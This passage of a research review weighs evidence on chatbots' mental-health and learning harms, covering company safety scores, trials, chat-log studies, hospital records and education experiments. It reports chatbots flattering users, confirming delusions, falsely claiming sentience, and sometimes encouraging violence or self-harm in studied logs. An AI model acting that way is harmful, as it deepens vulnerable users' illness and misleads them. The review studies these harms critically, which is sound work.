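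Google, Meta and Character.AI don't seem to publish separate scores for delusions or emotional reliance, but Character.AI and Meta have taken stronger action than any of the companies that do. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and Meta suspended teenagers' access to its own AI characters in early 2026. Both companies were under heavy public pressure, and neither needed a benchmark to decide that a product was wrong for a group of users. This suggests that companies aren't always waiting for better measurement before they act.

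| Company | Harm tested | Method | Published result | Threshold | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delusions and mania, self-harm, emotional reliance | Difficult conversations, simulated users, real use, clinicians | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.981, 0.901 and 0.961 with simulated users | A "safety bar" without a public number | A general promise to block launches over bad behaviour, but no set score |
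| Anthropic | Suicide and self-harm, sycophancy | Single messages, long conversations, takeover of real conversations | Claude Opus 4.5: 86% appropriate in long conversations | None in its safety framework | No written rule |
| Google | Manipulation, under its safety framework | Tests of a model's power to change beliefs and behaviour | No separate mental health score known | One exploratory level, for severe harm | Only through that level |
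| xAI | Sycophancy, dishonesty | Automated tests | Sycophancy up from 7% to about 20% | Dishonesty below 50%, nothing for sycophancy | Only through the dishonesty limit |
| Meta | No separate test known | – | – | None known | Suspended teenagers' access to AI characters without one |
| Character.AI | No separate test known | – | – | None known | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s without one |

Readers can't use the table to rank the companies, because each company writes its own test conversations and decides what counts as a good reply. A score of 86% at Anthropic might reflect better or worse replies than 90% at OpenAI.

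### How much of the charge survives

Even one company's scores are hard to compare over time. In October 2025 OpenAI scored the August version of GPT-5 at 0.273 on mental health, then scored the same version at 0.251 two weeks later. Over the same two weeks, the October version's score rose from 0.926 to 0.944. OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change. That is sensible if they are improving, but readers can therefore trust only comparisons within a single system card.

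Outsiders also lack most of what they would need to repeat the tests, including the conversations, the full guides and the instructions to the automated graders. They can talk to the models themselves, as Nepal and colleagues did, which is a valuable check on the companies. But they can't learn this way how often real users get a bad reply, because only the company can see the real conversations.

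It is no longer fair to say that OpenAI neglects users' acute distress. It has worked with many clinicians, built tests that can reveal weaknesses in its own models, and published two results that did. If it had wanted only good publicity, it could have left out the simulated users, or at least the drop in performance on self-harm.

The narrower complaint, that companies measure these harms but don't let the results stop a release, is much better supported. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. It then released two models with worse results on its own tests, and said both times that it would investigate afterwards. It may have had good reasons each time, and a release rule that allowed some judgement might have let both models through. But no company seems to have publicly described delaying a release because of a mental health score.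 Companies may have done so privately, but they would have little reason to hide it, since it would be their best answer to critics.

The original criticism is still almost entirely right about cognitive harm. OpenAI tests whether a reply is safe for someone who is suicidal, deluded or too attached to the chatbot. These tests don't cover a student who has stopped writing her own essays, so a model could get a perfect score on all of them and still write her next essay for her.

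## Whether chatbots cause psychological harm, and how often

A company can't tell from the number of distressed users whether its chatbot affected their distress. OpenAI estimates that a million or more ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT may have made some of them worse and helped others, and many might have felt the same without it.

It is hard to tell whether chatbots cause psychological harm, partly because of the base rate, meaning how common a condition is before AI has any effect. About one American adult in twenty reports having had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, according to the federal government's annual survey on drug use and health. A product with hundreds of millions of users would therefore have many suicidal users even if it did them no harm.

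People also choose whether to talk to a chatbot, and those who are struggling have more reason to. This is called self-selection. Callers to a crisis line are much more likely than other people to be suicidal, but that isn't evidence that the crisis line made them suicidal.

Reverse causation is a related problem, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. The man who suspects his neighbours may have started talking to a chatbot every night because his suspicions were already keeping him awake. The chatbot could still have made those suspicions worse. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental illness, proposes a feedback loop between a user's own biases and a chatbot's tendency to agree.

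Randomized trials deal with these problems because people are assigned a chatbot by chance. They therefore deserve the most weight, although they have mostly measured milder outcomes than delusions or suicide.

### The four-week trial of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. Participants got a ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups of about 109 people each. Each group combined one mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with one type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice).

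The trial measured four outcomes by questionnaire: loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4), socialising with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use of it (1 to 5). Only some of the findings are based on comparisons between randomly assigned groups.

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| The assigned groups did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. | Random assignment |
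| On average, people ended the month less lonely but also socialising less. | Comparison of before and after, with no group that went without a chatbot |
| People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever group they were in. | Correlation |
| People who trusted the chatbot more, or saw it as a friend, were more dependent on it. | Correlation |
| For the same amount of use, people with a voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text. | Random assignment, weakened by an adjustment for time spent |

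The last finding appears in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from OpenAI and MIT that summarises the same trial. Its apparent conflict with the first finding comes from adjusting for usage time. People spent more time with the voices than with text, so the assignment partly determined their usage time. Someone who typed for ten minutes a day may have been keener on chatbots, or lonelier, than someone who talked to an engaging voice for just as long. Comparing the two brings back some of the self-selection that the random assignment had removed.

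The correlations were mostly small. Each extra point of trust in the chatbot went with 0.13 points more dependence on the five-point scale, and each extra point of seeing it as a friend went with 0.04 points more. The differences were somewhat larger for people whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender, who ended up 0.17 points lonelier and 0.16 points more dependent. The researchers assigned the voices at random, so the voice might have caused this, but the finding comes from an exploratory analysis of many characteristics and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

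The lack of a difference between groups is weak evidence that chatbots are harmless. Every group used a chatbot, so the groups would have looked alike even if all the versions had made people slightly worse off. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the time of year could have affected how lonely people were. The trial was also too small to rule out subtle effects. With about 327 people using each of the three modes, it could reliably detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

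Of the 2,539 people who joined the trial, 981 completed it. Some of the others may have stopped because the chatbot upset them, or because $100 wasn't enough to make five minutes a day worthwhile. Most of those who finished used the chatbot for roughly the required minimum, which was 140 minutes over the month. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for three hours a night.

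In other randomised studies, Kirk and colleagues established neither benefit nor harm to psychosocial health over a month in Britain, and Cheng and colleagues found that one flattering conversation could change how people judged a dispute and what they intended to do about it. So there is good evidence that chatbots can affect people's thinking and intentions, at least briefly. These trials do not show that chatbots cause lasting damage to mental health, and they were not designed to find rare cases of it.

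### Heavy users

Phang and colleagues also studied people who were using ChatGPT of their own accord. They ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, dependence or the use of pet names. They then compared a random sample of voice mode users with "power users", who had been among the thousand people sending the most voice messages on at least one day.

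Every sign was more common in the power users' conversations, some more than twice as common. But in a survey with 4,076 responses, the two groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality. Most people in both groups did not consider it a friend.

The differences among the power users themselves were bigger. Of about 6,000 who mostly spoke English, the majority almost never showed most of the signs. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over the three-month study, most people's conversations became less emotional or stayed the same, but a few people's became steadily more emotional. OpenAI could not tell whether the model or something else in their lives, such as a divorce, had caused the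 increase.

If serious harm is concentrated in a group this small, it can easily go unnoticed in an average. Suppose a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand. A trial with 981 people would include about one of them, and that person's scores would barely change the average. The trial's results are therefore compatible with a chatbot that harms nobody, but also with one that seriously harms a million of its billion users.

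### Risky conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for signs of harm in ordinary chatbot conversations. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, if a woman asks whether her partner is manipulative and the chatbot says yes without question, her beliefs may become less accurate. If it writes an angry message that she sends unchanged, she may later regret it.

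The researchers could not see what happened to users afterwards, so they mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead someone in that direction. Claude Opus 4.5 rated about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones. Anthropic reports these rates of severe potential:

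- distorted beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion: about 1 in 1,300 conversations;
- distorted value judgements: about 1 in 2,100;
- distorted actions: about 1 in 6,000.

Mild cases of each type were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and severe potential was more likely in those conversations.

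The Decoder scaled up the first of these rates to about 76,000 conversations a day, which implies a total of roughly 100 million daily conversations. It is hard to convert this count into a number of people affected. If everyone had ten conversations a week and the risk were spread evenly, about 1 user in 130 would have a severely distorting conversation each week. If most of the severely distorting conversations came from a few heavy users, as Phang and colleagues' results might suggest, far fewer people would be affected, but each of them would be in much more danger.

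Evidence that a user had acted on such a conversation was rarer, appearing in fewer than 1% of conversations on each subject. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted people because of a conspiracy theory Claude had endorsed. Others had sent messages Claude wrote for them, then regretted it. Anthropic calls this reasonable evidence, not confirmation, because it comes only from what users said in the chat.

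Users' ratings suggest that harm is hard to count by asking people about it. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, but stayed favourable when users seemed to have acted on false beliefs. Many people with delusions would probably tell a researcher that the chatbot had helped them, so a survey of dissatisfied users would miss them.

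The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The data cover only conversations that users chose to rate, and Anthropic can't tell whether the rise came from a change in the model, in the users, or in which conversations they chose to rate.

### Delusions in clinical records

"AI psychosis" usually means that a person's psychotic symptoms, especially delusions, began or worsened while they were using a chatbot heavily. It is not an established diagnosis, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review for psychiatrists, concludes that current evidence can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles among 3,137 search results, and only seven were mainly about AI psychosis. Another 36 were about dependence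 on chatbots, which correlates with symptoms of poor mental health, but self-selection or reverse causation could explain that correlation.

The best clinical data so far come from an October 2026 cohort study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for mentions of AI in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder, and two raters then read the notes the search found. In 28 patients, or 0.013% of everyone who received care, the notes described chatbot use that had worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot, and 17 had used one harmlessly, for example to look up recipes.

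The figure of 0.013% is probably too low. It counts a case only if the patient mentions the chatbot and the clinician writes it down, and Bergson and colleagues recommend that clinicians start asking about AI routinely. It also excludes people who never sought care. The denominator is people in mental health care, most of whom don't have psychosis, so the share among psychotic patients must be higher.

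The hospital study's figure is probably similar to OpenAI's by coincidence, although Bergson and colleagues think the hospital figure "converges" with it. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. The hospital study covers more than three years and counts only patients whose clinicians linked their worsening to a chatbot.

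The study gives a better idea of who is at risk. Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a much larger share than in either of the other groups. People may be especially vulnerable when a psychosis is just beginning and they can still partly doubt it. But clinicians may also ask more about recent events, including chatbot conversations, when they first meet a patient.

Chatbots rarely seemed to start the illness. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. In six cases, the AI had become the object of the delusion. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before.

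That makes it harder to blame a chatbot for the illness, but the harm still matters. If a delusion would have faded in a week and a chatbot helps it last six months, the chatbot has done serious damage, even though the person was already ill. A company that wants to protect its users should probably worry more about worsening existing illness than about making healthy people psychotic, since worsening seems more common.

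Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and that model was sycophantic, at least after its April 2025 update. But the number of people using chatbots also grew enormously in those two years, so the number of cases would probably have risen with any model. The researchers accept that their design can't show causation.

### Chat logs and individual cases

The hospital records contain only clinicians' descriptions of the conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed what the chatbots wrote. The study collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many participants came from a support group for such people, and some had appeared in news stories. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

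The researchers developed 28 labels for what users and chatbots said and used a language model to apply them to every message. The model labeled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of chatbots' messages as falsely presenting the chatbot as sentient.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages counted as sycophantic. That category includes summarising what the user has just said, which the chatbots did in 36.3% of their messages and which good counsellors also do. It is more worrying that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages gave the user or the conversation grand significance, for instance by telling a user that an idea could be worth billions.

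The chatbots also handled crises unreliably. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time and encouraged it a third of the time. (One passage in the paper puts the rate of encouragement at 17%, which may be a mix-up of these two numbers.)

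Moore and colleagues also found that conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. The romance may have kept people talking, but people who already intended to talk for a long time may also have been more likely to become romantic.

These findings don't give a rate of harm for ordinary users, because the researchers chose people who had reported harm and dropped any logs without signs of delusion. The study also had no comparison group, and nobody knows how often GPT-4o told contented users that their ideas were of historic importance. If it did so just as often, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people came to harm. The automated labels agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time overall, but did little better than chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

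The logs show that chatbots in real use sometimes encourage delusions and violence over long periods, which is enough to establish a fault in the product. A company doesn't need to know how much the fault contributed to a person's illness before fixing it.

Single cases can show how hard it is to separate a chatbot's effects from other causes of harm. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania. His chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The drugs would probably have made him ill without the chatbot, but a manic patient who is told that his doctors are wrong may be slower to accept treatment.

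*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 viewpoint by clinicians in *JMIR Mental Health*, says that a minority of users drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. It also lists less obvious harms, including lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people. If lost sleep contributes to the drift, a chatbot could do harm just by being available at 4 a.m., even if all its replies were sensible.

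Another paper in the same journal, by researchers in London, got more attention. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* that the paper linked emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worse psychiatric symptoms, harmful advice and suicidal acts. The paper draws on existing studies, whose evidence of causation is mostly weak, so it can't provide stronger evidence for the headline's claim that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm.

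News coverage gives an even less reliable impression of frequency. ICT&Health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026) describes an analysis of 71 news articles that covered only 36 cases between them. In a *JMIR Mental Health* study of such reports, Chung (2026) found that they concentrate on severe outcomes, particularly suicides of young people. Online forums are skewed too. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed 2,428 Reddit posts and found that trouble with self-control was the most common theme, but one of the two forums they used was r/ChatbotAddiction, which is likely to attract such posts. These sources can help identify kinds of harm to look for, but they are nearly useless for estimating how common each kind is.

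### Evidence of benefit

Claims that chatbots help people should be held to the same standards as claims of harm. The strongest evidence of benefit is a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy. Moore and colleagues report that American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly more with Therabot than similar people on a waiting list. At least in design, this is better evidence than anyone has of lasting harm. Some of the improvement may have come from getting any attention at all, because people on a waiting list know they are not yet being helped.

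The result doesn't transfer easily to ChatGPT. Diel and colleagues note that clinical studies usually involve professional oversight or special safeguards, whereas much of the reported harm comes from people using general-purpose chatbots on their own. The best evidence of benefit and the most alarming evidence of harm are therefore mostly about different products, and both could be right. The comparison also suggests that design and supervision make a large difference.

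Evidence for the benefits of ordinary chatbots is weaker. *Tool or Companion?* mentions research in several countries that links emotional attachment to chatbots with feeling supported and less lonely. But people who find a chatbot comforting are more likely to become attached to it, so self-selection could again explain the link. Loneliness fell on average in Fang and colleagues' trial, but it might have fallen without a chatbot. Users in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey reported impressively high satisfaction, but this is only their own opinion.

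Some people believe that a chatbot kept them alive. Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and reported in 2024 that 30 of them credited the app with stopping their suicidal thoughts. These people deserve to be taken as seriously as the families who blame a chatbot for a death. No one can be sure in either case what would have happened otherwise, although a detailed record of the conversations can make one explanation much more plausible. A survey of current users can't include anyone who has died, so it will tend to include more people the app saved than people it failed.

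Possible benefits matter when deciding whether to release a chatbot. If chatbots help more people than they hurt, the best policy might be to improve how they handle dangerous conversations and leave the others unchanged.

### An illustration with a billion users

Even a tiny effect on suicide could matter a great deal, because so many people use chatbots. This illustration, which is not an estimate of chatbots' actual effects, assumes a billion users whose suicide rate without chatbots would equal the world average, which the World Health Organization puts at about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Real users differ from the world population in age, income and country, so their rate could be higher or lower.

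| | Chatbots have no effect | Chatbots make things slightly worse | Chatbots make things slightly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides per 100,000 users a year | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Suicides among a billion users | 90,000 | 91,000 | 89,000 |
| Change in the rate | none | up 1.1% | down 1.1% |

Among a billion chatbot users, about 90,000 would die by suicide every year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of them would have talked to a chatbot beforehand, some of them about suicide, so news reports of such deaths would appear whether chatbots increased suicides, reduced them or had no effect. A change of one death per million users would mean a thousand more or fewer deaths a year.

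No current study could detect that change. In a perfect trial, half of the participants would use a chatbot for a year, the other half wouldn't, and everyone would follow the instructions. To have an 80% chance of finding a rise from 9.0 to 9.1 at the usual level of statistical significance, that trial would need about 1.4 billion people in each half, more than all the users in the example. In a trial like Fang and colleagues', with 981 people for four weeks, the expected number of suicides is about 0.007, so researchers would have to run it about 150 times to expect one suicide, whatever its cause.

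National death records would not settle the question either. Among a billion people, chance typically moves the yearly number of suicides by only about 300, so researchers could detect a thousand extra deaths if they knew exactly how many to expect. They don't know this, because suicide rates often change by more than 1% from year to year for other reasons, such as unemployment, and chatbot users differ from other people in many ways that affect the risk.

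Researchers could detect a larger effect in principle. If a new model raised the suicide rate by 10% compared with the old one, a trial would need about 18 million people on each model to detect it. OpenAI has enough users for this and already runs A/B tests. But it doesn't know which users have died, and finding out would mean linking private conversations to death records. A 10% rise would also mean 9,000 more suicides a year among a billion users, so a company could hardly justify waiting a year for the result.

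The totals in the table can also hide harm. If chatbots prevented 3,000 suicides and caused 2,000, total suicides would fall by 1,000, and companies could truthfully say that their products saved lives. But 2,000 people would have died because of a chatbot, and a better model might have saved many of them while also preventing the other 3,000 suicides.

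## Whether chatbots weaken learning, judgement and independence

A few hundred volunteers may be enough to test whether a chatbot makes people worse at thinking, whereas no feasible trial could detect a tiny change in the suicide rate. If chatbots weaken learning, they probably do so slightly in a great many people, and researchers can look for this effect by testing every volunteer.

Cognitive harm is hard to measure because it builds up over years and has no clinical threshold. A psychiatrist can diagnose a delusion, but there is no diagnosis for a student who reasons slightly less well than she would have without a chatbot, and she may not notice the difference herself.

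A student who asks a chatbot for an essay has handed over a task, which may do no harm if she spends the evening on something more useful. If she later can't write an essay alone, she has lost a skill or, more likely, never acquired it. She might also keep the skill but lose the inclination to judge for herself, so she no longer looks for flaws in the chatbot's argument even though she could find them.

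### Experiments that take the chatbot away

The most direct test is to let people work with a chatbot, take it away and compare them with people who never had it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Participants worked through a series of fraction or reading problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. A session took about 15 minutes.

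| Results without help | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass that check with the AI's help. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

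These results don't show the loss of an existing skill, because people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The AI group had practised less, and some may also have lost patience. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow. But participants earned the same money whether they tried or not, and a student in a real exam has more reason to persist. Nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

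In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may have done better because they were more diligent.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem by assigning the type of help at random. They ran four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. During practice, some classes had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Others had a tutoring version, which was given solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers and instructed to offer hints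 without revealing the answer. The remaining classes had only their books and notes.

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used books. Those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as the book group, so its safeguards prevented the harm but didn't produce extra learning.

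The exam was hard, and pupils without AI averaged 32 marks out of 100, so the 17% drop was a loss of only about 5 marks, or a fifth of a standard deviation. The plain chatbot gave a correct answer only about half the time, but Bastani and colleagues found that its mistakes were probably not the main cause of the lower exam scores, and that pupils' most common message to it was "What is the answer?"

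The pupils with the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version thought they had done better in the exam than they had. A company therefore can't find this harm by asking its users whether they are learning.

### A trial in which AI helped

An ordinary chatbot can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in half of the laboratory sessions could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, they scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Rule-breaking during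 the first test may account for about a fifth of the early gain, but no one broke the rules a week later.

The students had different tasks, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the Turkish one. The pupils in Turkey needed to practise a method, and they could skip the practice by asking for the answer. The undergraduates needed to understand new material, and most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. They also had a fixed amount of time, so having the chatbot couldn't lead them to stop much earlier. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result doesn't mean widespread use of AI will improve learning overall.

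A few students had the chatbot do the work for them. Their essays got much higher marks than those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone when they wrote unaided a week later. This group was only 9% of the AI users, probably six or seven people. The result is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the rest of the literature. Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that steered some learners towards using the same AI tool as a tutor, and in four of them this raised later test scores.

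They also pooled 14 earlier trials that tested students without AI, and found that those who had previously had access to it scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on average than those who had not. Students who had used Bastani and colleagues' plain chatbot scored lower by the same amount. The average is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular product, especially as some of the trials used specially designed tutors.

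Other meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are less encouraging. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten studies of people learning to program and found a small gain of 0.14 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance. Studies that report larger gains often measure the quality of work done with AI rather than learning. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticises an analysis of 69 studies that reported a gain of 0.7 in "academic performance", because good work done with AI doesn't show that the student learned anything. The same caution applies to OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking*, which reports that access to ChatGPT improved students' work on an assignment in a trial with more than 1,000 students.

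Some of the research on both sides has been poor. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports that Springer Nature retracted a favourable meta-analysis of 51 studies in April 2026 because of discrepancies. According to Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026), a journal is investigating an alarming study of 1,923 adults after critics questioned its design and ethics approval and found that it cites a paper that doesn't exist.

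### Months and years of use

Most of these experiments lasted between fifteen minutes and a few weeks, which is much too short to measure a harm that builds up over years. One randomised trial waited six weeks before testing Brazilian business students, and those who had studied with unrestricted ChatGPT remembered 11 percentage points less, according to a blog post about the trial (maroffo, 2026). The post also criticises people who called the loss permanent, since nobody tested the students again.

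*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils in central China over 30 months, during which the share using AI rose from almost none to about 80%. After six months of use, pupils' homework scores were 18% higher and they finished each assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Losses in the entrance exams for high school and university grew to 24% and 18% over about two years, so a short experiment would have missed most of the decline.

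Strömberg and colleagues compared each pupil's progress with that of pupils who never took up AI. This is convincing only if the two groups would otherwise have progressed alike. A pupil who is losing interest in school might start using AI for homework, and their marks might have fallen anyway. Pupils also reported their own start dates, although teachers told them to check when they had registered. The loss is also very large. Even when expressed in the more conservative way, it is more than three times the effect in Turkey in standard deviations.

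The losses were concentrated among the roughly four fifths of AI users who finished their homework suspiciously fast and did well on it. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well as them in exams. This pattern makes it more plausible that AI use caused the losses. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) provides similar evidence from millions of interactions with an online mathematics platform. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), after ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the problems AI could solve and later did worse on supervised questions.

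The loss in China also seems to be shrinking. The loss after five months of use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, perhaps because pupils or teachers were adapting.

### Skills that people already have

Most of this evidence is about people failing to learn something, and there is much less evidence that experts lose skills they already have. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) discusses a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. This drop is worrying, but other things may have changed over the same period, including which patients the doctors examined without AI.

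By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which adults who had used AI showed no harm after the researchers removed it. Less educated participants even kept some of their gains. The follow-up came immediately after the task, so the experiment can't rule out a slow decline.

The best-known study in this field is weak. Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Those who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered them poorly. The researchers called this "cognitive debt". They also reported that ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, but only 18 people took part in that last session, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026)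 notes. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) criticises the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings, and inconsistent and incomplete reporting.

Even if the analysis were perfect, weak brain activity during the writing would mostly show that people had handed over the task. It wouldn't by itself show that they were losing the ability to write.

### The disposition to judge for oneself

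Evidence on whether people stop using their own judgement comes mainly from surveys. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used AI at work. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who had more confidence in themselves reported more. Their remaining critical thinking had shifted towards checking the AI's output and fitting it into their work.

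That is not necessarily a loss, because checking also takes judgement, as it does for an editor. It becomes a loss if people stop checking. The survey can't show whether AI causes this, because people may think less about easy tasks and also trust AI more with them. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students and found that those who trusted and routinely used AI reported less reflection and less need to understand their coursework. The researchers suspect a cycle in which weaker habits lead to more reliance, but the pattern could also arise because AI attracts students who never much wanted to understand the material.

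A four-week MIT study tested judgement more directly by asking 67 people whether news headlines and images were genuine, according to Ifeng's *New study: over-reliance on AI weakens critical thinking* (2026), a Chinese news report. They were 21% more accurate with an AI assistant, but by the fourth week their unaided judgements of new images were 15.3% worse than at the start. The sample is small, and boredom or harder images might explain part of the decline.

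### Calculators and search engines

People had similar worries about calculators and search engines, and most people manage well enough without doing long division by hand. As with those tools, handing a task to a chatbot can free someone for better work. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) gives the example of a student who leaves the arithmetic to a tool and concentrates on explaining why an equation applies.

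But with a calculator, she still has to decide which sum to do and write that explanation herself. A chatbot can do both, as well as the sum. Older search engines gave her pages that she still had to read and compare. With a chatbot she can skip all of this work, in nearly every school subject. But a chatbot can also patiently explain fractions for hours to a child who is stuck, which a calculator can't do.

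For some skills, unaided performance may not matter if a chatbot will always be available. If a doctor never examines a patient without AI, the patient should care about how many adenomas the two find together. But Liu and colleagues point out that a child needs fractions to understand algebra later, even if a machine can do the fractions. People also need some knowledge of a subject to notice when a chatbot is wrong. This matters less in school mathematics now that models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did in 2023, but it still matters where answers are hard to check. There is a precedent in aviation, where American regulators have advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they can still fly when it fails.

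### Cognitive liberty and mental integrity

Some lawyers and ethicists regard threats to the mind as violations of rights. In 2017 Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four new human rights to address neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or alter brain activity. These rights include cognitive liberty, which is the freedom to use or refuse such technology, and mental integrity, which is protection from the harm it could do. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which gives related ideas international support but doesn't bind governments.

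These rights don't fit the student and her essays well. Ienca and Andorno define a threat to mental integrity as involving direct manipulation of neural signals, without consent and with harmful results. A chatbot works through words, and she chose to use it. Other writers, such as the legal scholar Nita Farahany, use "cognitive liberty" more broadly to mean self-determination over one's mind. A manipulative chatbot could violate that, but so could a rule that stopped an adult from handing her essays over to a chatbot.

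Neither version identifies a harm that a company could measure, because a person can freely give up a skill, or can resist an attempt at manipulation and lose nothing. The idea is more useful for deciding what users should be able to control, such as whether a chatbot gives hints or full answers.

### What a framework could measure

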